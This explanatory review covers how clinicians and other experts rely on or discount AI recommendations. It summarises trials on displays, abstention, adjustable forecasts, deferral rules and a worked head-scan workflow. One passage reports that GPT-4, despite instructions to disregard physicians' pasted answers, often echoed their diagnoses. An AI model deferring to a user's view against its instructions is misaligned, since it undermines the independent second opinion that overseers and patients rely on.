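Lack of effort is also an unlikely cause, because paying some radiologists for accuracy did not significantly change the results. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, which is evidence against one version of the legal explanation, that fear of being sued makes them willing to raise an estimate but not to lower it.

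The influence of professional identity is harder to establish. Doctors may resist a tool that seems to devalue what they spent years learning. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reported that the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to portrayals of AI as smarter than physicians, saying these diminish physicians' expertise. They issued their statement the day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions.

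Public statements by professional bodies don't show how doctors use recommendations. If identity had a strong effect, doctors would accept advice from a fellow specialist more readily than the same kind of advice from an AI, but the internal medicine faculty did not. A direct test would describe the same tool to some doctors as an assistant and to others as their superior, then compare how they used it, but none of these experiments did that.

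Visible errors are the cause of discounting with the clearest experimental support, because Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people saw the algorithm perform. But they cannot explain all of it. The Danish doctors had not seen the AI fail on their own patients, yet they gave it less weight than the dipstick. Longer experience with a tool can also reduce discounting. The radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs rejected fewer of its positive findings in the second year than in the first, although they must have seen some of its mistakes by then.

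Workload may affect whether experts look at the advice at all. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the trial, even though reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

Each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight. Doctors used it selectively and were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations.

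Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible but unproven. Doctors were not randomly assigned to longer or shorter shifts, and the patients or tasks late in a shift may differ from those at the start. Fatigue within a shift also doesn't easily explain a decline over four weeks. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found the tool less useful than they had hoped.

The trial measured whether doctors opened the tool, not how much weight they gave to its advice. Opening SHAKED took effort, so a tired doctor could save time by ignoring it. If a tool displays its answer automatically, accepting it may be quickest. A heavy workload could therefore lead doctors to rely too little on one tool and too much on another, but the trial could not test this.

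The remaining explanation is that experts differ in whether they can observe outcomes. A radiologist who never learns what happened to a patient can't discover that the AI was right when they overruled it or wrong when they followed it, so a habit of doing either can last for years. But Dietvorst's participants judged a good model too harshly after seeing outcomes, and the physicians in the study by Viñas and colleagues followed a bad model even though they saw outcomes. The effect may depend on whether experts see a long record of both their own results and the model's, or only single results that they can explain away. A hospital whose radiologists rarely hear about outcomes could test this by sending such a record to a random half of them and comparing how the two groups respond to the same AI.

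## What helps experts follow the model when it is right and reject it when it is wrong?

Most attempts to improve how experts use a model change what appears beside its recommendation, for example by adding sources, reasons or a confidence score. Each addition can increase the number of correct decisions without making experts better at spotting bad advice.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, only the model was right in 180 disputes and only the expert in 80. Suppose the expert switches to the model's answer in 40% of the disputes where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, and so makes 848 correct decisions in total. A new display then raises both rates by 20 percentage points. The total rises to 868, but the expert is no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the 180 and the 80 were swapped, making the expert more accurate than the model, the same display would reduce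 the total by 20.

A display makes people better at judging advice only if it widens the gap between how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

### Cited sources

Language models can list the documents behind an answer, which in principle lets a doctor check it. Chanda and colleagues studied how doctors use such lists. Their system, CORA, searches skin-disease guidelines and textbooks, answers from the passages it finds, and shows the ones it used. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They marked whether each source supported that answer, then kept or changed their own.

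The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, and only one physician did worse overall. When they disagreed with the model, their response depended heavily on their opinion of the sources.

| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA's was wrong |
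|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases and kept it in the other 35%. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for that 35% runs from 17% to 53%. But the interval for the comparison figure of 92% starts at 79%, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

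The table does not prove that the sources changed the physicians' minds. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have read the passages generously. Some wrong answers may also be plausible without any sources, and passages that seem to support them may be easy to find. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, passages that only cover the same topic, or no passages. Chanda and colleagues propose such an experiment.

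The study also can't show that the sources caused the overall gain, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. Every physician got a second look at each question, which may have helped a little. Searching the literature raised the underlying model's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on similar questions, so much of the benefit may have come from a model that could already answer more of the questions correctly than the physicians could.

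The physicians were right to pay attention to the sources. When most of those rating a question saw support in the sources, CORA was correct 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But physicians gave the sources too much weight, both when they saw support and when they didn't. Of the disputes in the table, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 where its sources looked useless, yet physicians usually rejected its advice in those cases. They settled 78 of the 219 disputes wrongly, and 61 of those errors were rejections of correct advice, so under-reliance was more common than the "false reliance" in the paper's title.

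A source can cover the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should distinguish sources that support the answer from those that are only on the same topic, and warn users when a search has found little. In the experiment, physicians had to rate every source, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. A busy doctor in a clinic may see that an answer has sources and never open them, so such warnings may matter more there.

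### Explanations and feedback

An explanation gives the model's reasons, such as the facts that counted most towards its recommendation. Whether it helps may depend on whether people later learn the right answer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They re-analysed the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, separating those that gave participants outcome feedback, meaning the right answer after each case, from those that did not.

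The table shows Hedges' g, which is positive when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is sound.

| Studies | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.3 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

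When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the estimated gain over the better of the two is positive, but its interval includes zero, so there may be no gain. There is somewhat stronger evidence that feedback makes a difference when people have explanations, with an estimated difference of 0.60 and an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

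This pattern may arise because experts who see outcomes can learn when the model's reasons are unreliable. Suppose a model approves loans for people with a high monthly income. A lender who sees which loans default may notice that many went to seasonal workers who applied in their best month. The next time the model recommends a loan based on high income, the lender can check whether that income is seasonal. Without seeing the defaults, the lender would know only that high income sounds like a good reason to lend.

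Berger and colleagues are cautious about their finding. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any outcome feedback, and only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations. No study randomly assigned feedback, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. The direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues adjusted, one at a time, for the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered.

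The average experiment in the re-analysis may not represent experienced staff, because participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Someone who uses a tool for years has far more chance to learn its weaknesses, but only if they hear about the outcomes. In three studies with data on every case, participants learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals to go by.

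People also have to read an explanation before it can help them. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment in which 363 business students set a rental price, received a recommendation from a human or an AI adviser, and could ask for the reasons. Only half asked, and students asked the AI less often than the human. Many who asked still kept their first price. Every recommendation would have increased their expected income, so the experiment could not test whether reasons help people reject bad advice.

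### Advice split by data source

Some models combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and blood results. A doctor might want to know whether both support the same conclusion. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of this kind of information on 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, who judged whether asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together.

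Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments. Half of each group received written explanations too. Participants never answered without the AI, so the rates below cover all of its advice, including advice that matched what they would have thought on their own.

| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap in percentage points |
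|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 11.7 |
| Separate assessments added | 74.7% | 64.2% | 10.5 |
| No explanations | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 |
| Explanations | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 |

Separate assessments made people follow more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. Explanations increased the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, but there was no reliable sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. The AI was right in 75% of cases, so following it more often was bound to help. Even the group with both additions made only 66.9% correct decisions, compared with the 75% it would have made by accepting all the advice.

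The separate assessments changed behaviour only when they agreed with each other. People then followed right advice 80% of the time, up from 71%, and wrong advice 75% of the time, up from 62.5%. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could share its errors. Participants may have counted them as two independent opinions, much as the radiologists had counted the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

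Showing the assessments changed nothing when they conflicted. Participants were right not to react, because a conflict did not make an error any more likely in this experiment. In the loan experiment described earlier, evaluators did make good use of conflicting reasons, and there a conflict seems to have meant that the model was more likely to be wrong. An organisation can check its own records to see whether conflicts predict errors. If they do, it could show the separate assessments only when they conflict and state how often the model is wrong in such cases. Mishra and colleagues suggest testing similar displays.

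### Reliability on similar cases

Sources and reasons leave the expert to work out how likely a recommendation is to be wrong, but a display can also give that likelihood directly. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 272 participants, showing a system's record on similar past cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not.

In the experiment described in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), members of the public guessed whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, using facts such as age, education and working hours. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. Participants learned the correct answer after every guess.

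| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% |
| Recommendation and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Recommendation and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Recommendation and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

The researchers calculated accuracy on similar people by training a second, simpler model to sort people into groups according to where the first model tended to make mistakes. The display showed the AI's success rate for the relevant group. Gurney and colleagues emphasise this measure, but an ordinary confidence score did at least as well.

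An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it cannot help anyone decide which recommendations to reject. Participants who saw it had about a third higher odds of following right advice than those who saw only the recommendation. Their odds of following wrong advice rose by almost the same amount, though that estimate is less certain. Participants who saw either of the case-by-case figures had about twice the odds of following right advice, with no measurable increase for wrong advice. These figures did more than the displays in the car experiment to help people follow right advice more often than wrong advice.

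The improvement depended on the figures being informative. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that half came with a low figure and half with a high one. Compared with participants who saw only the recommendation, those who also saw the AI's confidence had 39% lower odds of following wrong advice when the figure was low, but 2.8 times the odds when it was high. For those who saw its accuracy on similar people, the odds were 45% lower with a low figure and 1.9 times as high with a high one.

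In Gurney and colleagues' study, when the AI was wrong but confident, participants who saw its record on similar cases were more likely to follow its advice than those who saw no figure. They were misled less than participants who saw a confidence score, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. These detailed results do not support the paper's description of the record as especially valuable in such cases.

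A hospital can check for this risk during shadow running by counting how many of a model's errors come with a high score. If most do, showing the score could make staff easier to mislead.

The results also call for caution because the improvements in accuracy were statistically significant only in comparison with the people who had no AI, whom the researchers recruited separately instead of assigning at random. None of the participants were experts, either. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also saw a probability for each case, and on average it did not make their estimates more accurate.

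### Withholding some recommendations

A model can also give no recommendation when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. The recommendations it does give should then contain fewer errors. But experts might lose patience with a tool that sometimes gives no recommendation, and attend less closely when it does give one.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested that reaction with 455 people recruited online. Each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card, and could revise them after seeing the AI's advice. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and this group saw "No advice available" on two decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers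 measured how often people accepted it.

| Participants' view of their own financial skill | Always advised | Sometimes no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The fall in the bottom row could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions probably is not. Participants' actual performance on the tasks did not predict how they reacted to abstention. The effect therefore seems to depend more on people's confidence in their skill than on the skill itself, and it may not carry over to trained professionals.

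Abstention seems to have kept confident users interested in the AI's advice. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance was about 60% in both groups before the AI first withheld advice. Afterwards, it was 67% in the group with abstention and 41% in the group that always received advice, even though the AI had given that group no bad advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with one's own. Confident users reported less effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, versus 2.6). But the researchers estimate that lower effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance differed, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

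The researchers in this experiment withheld the AI's advice at random, rather than because the AI was unsure, and made sure that all the advice it gave was sound. This let them study people's reaction to abstention separately from any improvement in the advice. But because accepting the advice was always harmless or beneficial, the experiment cannot show whether abstention helps people reject wrong advice. If confident users simply become more receptive, they may accept more of the errors that remain.

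### Letting people adjust the answer

An organisation can also give experts some control over the model's output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had earlier run experiments on people who had seen a model err. Their *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its answers.

Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could use their own forecasts or a model's, which the researchers told them were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

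People chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, 47% chose a model they could not change. The share was 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. On average, those who could adjust the forecasts used only about half to two thirds of the adjustment they were allowed.

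Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts made more accurate forecasts, but mainly because more of them used the model. A third experiment compared the methods more directly by assigning each person one method for the first ten forecasts. Those who had to use the model unchanged did better than those who could alter its forecasts freely, and about as well as those who could alter them by up to 10 percentiles. For the next ten forecasts, participants chose their own method.

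| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

The difference between the top two rows could easily be chance, so small adjustments made the model more acceptable without making its forecasts noticeably better or worse. Adjustments also worked when the forecasts came from another person, so the effect may have more to do with wanting a say in the result than with disliking algorithms.

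A tight limit on adjustments is safe when the person knows nothing that the model doesn't, as in these experiments. It would do harm in a broken-leg case, such as when a planner knows that a retailer has promised to double its order. The planner cannot correct the forecast if they can move it by only 2%. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters have important private information, and call for tests with professionals.

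Later work found a smaller benefit and a drawback. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. About two thirds chose the algorithm, and the option to adjust its recommendations raised that share by 7 percentage points. The increase may have been smaller than in the earlier experiments because participants were not giving up their own forecasts.

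But people who could adjust recommendations were less likely to step in when the recommendations were at their worst, and Sele and Chugunova conclude that the arrangement made decisions less accurate. They expect the balance to depend on how reliable the algorithm is, how much expertise the person has, and whether the person can see and understand the information the algorithm used.

An organisation could allow only small routine adjustments but let experts go further when they name a relevant fact that the model lacked. This would keep most of the appeal of having some control. Neither team tested such a rule, and it would not help with the errors that Sele and Chugunova's participants left uncorrected, because an expert has to notice a bad recommendation before changing it.

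## How should the decision be divided between the model and the expert?

Even with better displays and limited adjustments, one expert still has to judge each recommendation. An organisation can also change who answers first, which cases reach the expert, and who settles a disagreement. Researchers have studied four main designs.

| Design | Steps | Where it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | The expert opens the case with the model's answer on the screen, then decides. | The model is more accurate than the expert, and its mistakes are easy to spot. |
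| Expert first | The expert records an answer, sees the model's, then keeps or changes their own. | Experts accept too much wrong advice, or often know things the model doesn't. |
| Model passes on hard cases | The model decides clear cases alone and sends the rest to the expert. | The expert is more accurate than the model on the cases it sends. |
| Second expert for disagreements | The expert and the model answer separately, and another expert decides where they differ. | The two experts tend to make different mistakes, and the organisation can afford the extra work. |

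### Two trials of doctors with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known trial of doctors with a language model, let physicians use OpenAI's GPT-4 as they liked instead of prescribing any of these designs. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases from real patients. All of them had their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Without knowing who had used GPT-4, graders scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

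The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

The physicians may not have seen answers as good as the ones that scored 92%, because they wrote their own instructions for GPT-4, whereas the researchers had refined theirs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also points out that the trial did not test why access to GPT-4 failed to help. The physicians may have written poor instructions, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions.

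Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring but prescribed how physicians worked with the AI. They set up GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the physician's, list the differences and criticise each diagnosis. Of 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered using their usual sources, submitted their answers to the AI, and then kept or revised them.

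| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual sources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, which is closer to its median of 89.5%.

Physicians did better with the AI than with the usual sources, whether they gave their own answer before or after seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues credit the structured exchange for the improvement over the earlier trial, since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both. That is plausible, but the trials took place a year apart, and the physicians in the later one had more experience with AI. Those who answered first also got a second look at each case, which may have helped a little by itself.

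The trial does not show which order is better. The three-point gap could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) than those who answered first. This was one of several comparisons in a small trial, so the result needs to be replicated. Among physicians who answered first, consulting the AI raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

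The order also affected the AI. Physicians who went first pasted their answers in with the case, and the AI sometimes followed those answers despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the model's answer before giving it the doctor's.

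Physicians did not beat the AI alone in either trial. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reports a similar pattern for diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer. Clinicians with AI support did about 8 points out of 100 better than clinicians alone, but about 2 points worse than the AI alone. A hospital that compared clinicians using AI only with unaided clinicians would have called the tool a success and missed that the AI did slightly better by itself.

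Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tested written second opinions on published cases and ranked a much newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, first. Stronger models may make experts less watchful. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical studies and describes a "dominance trap", in which people correct a much stronger AI too rarely for the pair to outperform the AI alone.

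### Answering before seeing the advice

Making experts answer first should keep them from adopting the model's view before they have formed their own. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer with radiologists who saw the AI's answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not slow them down.

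Reducing how often the expert agrees with the model helps only if the expert is more accurate than the model. In the earlier example with 848 correct decisions out of 1,000, suppose answering first makes the expert 10 percentage points less likely to switch to the model's answer, whether the model is right or wrong. The number of correct decisions then falls to 838. If the expert were more accurate than the model, the same change would add 10 correct decisions.

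Requiring an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. In an online experiment on these methods, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In some rounds participants saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. In others they had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

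| Result | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance but did not measurably improve their overall results. The figures imply that participants found the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals the AI got right, down from about 72% when they saw its advice immediately. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss cancelled out most of the gain from resisting its bad advice. Participants got better at telling good advice from bad, but they would still have done better by accepting every suggestion.

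On average, participants were only modestly less satisfied with the forcing designs. They rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) and were slightly less willing to use them, though that second difference could be chance. But people who enjoy demanding mental work, who gained the most from these designs, clearly liked them less. Across the experiment, participants caught more of the AI's errors with the designs they trusted and liked least. An employer who picks the design staff prefer could therefore let more errors through.

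A pause also doesn't help people who can't find the error. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task. A radiologist can use a pause to look again at the spot the model marked, but a psychiatrist with only a risk score has much less to check.

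### Passing on the hard cases

Under deferral, the model decides some cases alone and passes the others to an expert. Experts never see the cases the model decides, so they cannot reject good advice on them.

Suppose the model in the 1,000-case example is confident about 700 cases and gets 686 of them right. It gets 214 of the other 300 right, for its usual total of 900. If the expert decides those 300 instead and gets 80% of them right, the total rises to 926, and the expert has 700 fewer cases to read. But cases that are hard for the model may be hard for people too. If the expert gets only 65% of the 300 right, the total falls to 881, which is worse than the model alone.

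The model's uncertainty is therefore not enough reason to pass on a case. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the rule is to pass it on when:

(expert's chance of being right − model's chance of being right) × harm of an error > cost of the expert's time

Suppose a wrong lending decision costs a bank $5,000 on average and an officer's review costs $60. If the officer is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of application and the model 71%, a review prevents $450 in losses on average, well above its $60 cost. If the model is right 98% of the time and the officer 86%, a review would make the decision worse even if it were free.

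The bank can estimate both chances from shadow running. Once the model starts deciding clear cases alone, officers stop seeing them, and the estimates go out of date. The bank should keep sending officers a random sample of those cases.

A model's stated confidence may be a poor basis for deciding whether to use its answer or the expert's. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates in 24 quiz matches. When the players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers did little better than chance.

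In the same matches, people often waited too long to stop an AI from acting alone. In one part of the game, the AI could answer without its teammates' approval unless they muted it. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of the mutings came after the ideal moment, so wrong answers might already have lost the team points. An organisation could avoid some of that delay by setting in advance the error rate at which the model may no longer decide alone.

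Experts may do better on the cases the model passes to them if they don't see its answer, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues usually did. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises an editorial in which Eric Topol, a physician and researcher, and Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, recommend separate roles more generally. They suggest that the AI could gather a patient's history before a radiologist reads the scan, or draft the report afterwards. A hospital could also vary the order, for example by having the AI review chest X-rays first overnight and letting the doctor go first when teaching residents. Topol and Rajpurkar call for trials of these proposals in real clinics.

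### Which part of a case needs a person?

Assessing a loan application or a patient's file requires several judgements, and an expert may need to make only some of them. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for choosing which ones.

1. Collect past cases in which both the AI and people scored every aspect.
2. For each aspect, use the AI's scores to predict the person's score. The difference between the prediction and the person's actual score is the part of the human judgement that the AI cannot supply.
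3. Measure how widely that difference varies from case to case, and how strongly it predicts the final outcome.
4. Calculate the value of asking a person about each aspect, and ask about those with the highest values:

value = relevance² × variance

Relevance is how far the predicted outcome moves for each point of difference. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the aspects' effects on the outcome simply add up, an aspect's value is how much asking about it alone would reduce the prediction's average squared error.

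An expert's time is not always best spent on the largest disagreement with the AI. In an invented example, a bank's AI and a loan officer each score three aspects of an application out of 100.

| Aspect | Typical gap between AI and officer | Standard deviation of the unpredicted part | Relevance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | 20 points | 2 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Business prospects | 6 points | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
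| Quality of paperwork | 10 points | 12 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The AI scores collateral about 20 points too high almost every time, so the bank can subtract 20 without asking anyone. The officer's view of the paperwork is hard to predict but has little to do with repayment. The gap is smallest for business prospects, but the officer's opinion of them is the most useful because it is both hard to predict and relevant to repayment.

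Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Inexpensive language models scored ten aspects of each paper, and the aim was to predict the average score human reviewers gave it on a 10-point scale. Predictions from GPT-5-mini's aspect scores alone were off by about 0.70 points. Human judgements on all ten aspects cut the error to 0.48. Combining the AI's scores with human judgements on only the three aspects the rule chose did equally well. When people judged only two aspects, choosing the two with the largest expected disagreement gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than using the rule.

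The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. A fixed list of these three performed just as well, and more complicated rules that adapted to each paper did slightly worse. In a bank or hospital, a short checklist may likewise work as well as software that chooses aspects separately for each case.

The test used old reviews, from which a language model had extracted the human judgements on each aspect. It measured how much of a full review three aspects can recover, but not whether reviewers make better decisions this way. The rule never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge aspects like ethics, whatever the formula gives. They also recommend full human reviews of a random sample of cases, because nobody would otherwise notice the AI's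 mistakes on the aspects that people skip.

### Settling disagreements

If the expert and the model answer separately, a fixed rule can combine their answers, so the expert doesn't have to judge the model's advice. Campagner and colleagues analyse several such rules, including one that gives a positive diagnosis only if both the expert and the model do, and one that gives it if either does.

The table applies these rules to 1,000 head scans, 100 of which show a bleed. It assumes that an expert is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, both on scans with a bleed and on those without, and that all errors are independent.

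| Rule | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| Report a bleed only if both see one | 28 | 18 | 954 |
| Report a bleed if either sees one | 2 | 252 | 746 |
| Let a second expert settle disagreements | 7 | 65 | 928 |

Requiring both the model and the expert to see a bleed gives the highest accuracy but also misses the most bleeds. Most scans are clear, so a rule that rarely raises an alarm is usually right. Using a second expert results in fewer missed bleeds and fewer false alarms than the model, but requires 260 extra readings.

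Berger and colleagues tested this use of a second person on their ten datasets, and it worked better than showing people the AI's answer as advice. In a comparison covering more than 50,000 human choices, it also worked better than advice with explanations, except where people were no more accurate than a coin toss. According to Berger and colleagues, people who receive advice do worse because they cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough and because they follow the AI too rarely. A second person who answers independently often reaches the AI's correct answer without being persuaded.

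On the averages given earlier, the second person would settle about 62% of disagreements correctly. That is better than people did with advice, but no better than always accepting the AI's answer. People tend to find the same cases hard, so a second person with the same training repeats some of the first one's mistakes. If second readers in the 1,000-case example sided with the first as often as people did in those datasets, the total would be about 885 instead of 928, which is below the model's 900. The second reader therefore needs more skill than the first or better information, such as another scan.

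### Exact scores or simple categories?

An organisation also has to decide how much of the model's output to show. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether experts would make better decisions if they saw less detail from the AI. The 149 loan specialists in the study, who had an average of 12 years' experience, each judged 50 real applications and earned a bonus for every correct decision. For some applications they saw no AI output. For others they saw the AI's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the applicant would repay on time, or only whether that score was above a threshold.

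| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 68% |
| Exact score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

With a threshold of 50, specialists also decided about 7% faster than with the exact score. The simpler message probably helped because specialists gave their own impression too much weight. A specialist with doubts about an applicant may ignore a score of 55, but "above 50" seems like stronger support because it covers scores of 90 too.

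The threshold has to be the point at which someone relying only on the AI would change the decision:

threshold = harm of wrongly approving ÷ (harm of wrongly approving + harm of wrongly refusing)

The experiment rewarded correct approvals and correct refusals equally, so the threshold for approving a loan was a 50% chance of repayment. If a bad loan cost a bank four times as much as turning away a good customer, the threshold would be 80%.

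The specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't, and would have been right 82% of the time if they had followed it. The experiment therefore shows how to get people to follow a better model, but not how to help them correct it. To correct the model, an officer who has just learned that an applicant lost a job needs to know whether the score was 51 or 99. The exact score also came without a recommendation, so some of the benefit may have come from giving clear advice rather than from hiding detail. In the earlier income-guessing experiment, people did well when they saw both a recommendation and a confidence figure. A bank could show the category first and the exact score on request, though Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test that.

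### A worked design for head scans

A hypothetical hospital wants a model to help find bleeds in emergency head scans. In shadow running, the model caught 90% of bleeds and correctly passed 95% of clear scans, while the hospital's radiologists caught 95% and passed 98%. The radiologists are more accurate and can see the patient's full record, so they should answer first. If 100 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed and the errors are independent, the radiologist and the model will disagree on about 75. No trial has tested the whole sequence below, but most of its steps draw on the evidence above.

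1. **The model reads the scan.** It stores its answer before the radiologist gives one, and the radiologist cannot see it. The hospital may still want to move flagged scans up the queue. If it also moves up other urgent scans, a scan's position won't reveal the flag.

2. **The radiologist answers.** They read the scan with the patient's record and enter "bleed", "no bleed" or "unsure". The system saves that answer permanently. An "unsure" scan goes straight to a second radiologist.

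3. **The model's answer appears.** The radiologist sees whether the model flagged the scan and where. The exact score is one click away.

4. **The radiologist confirms or changes the answer.** An override is a final answer that differs from the model's on the same question, bleed or no bleed. Choosing a different treatment isn't an override. If the model received the wrong images, staff run it again and record an input error. The system also records when a radiologist switches to the model's answer, since those changes can be mistakes too.

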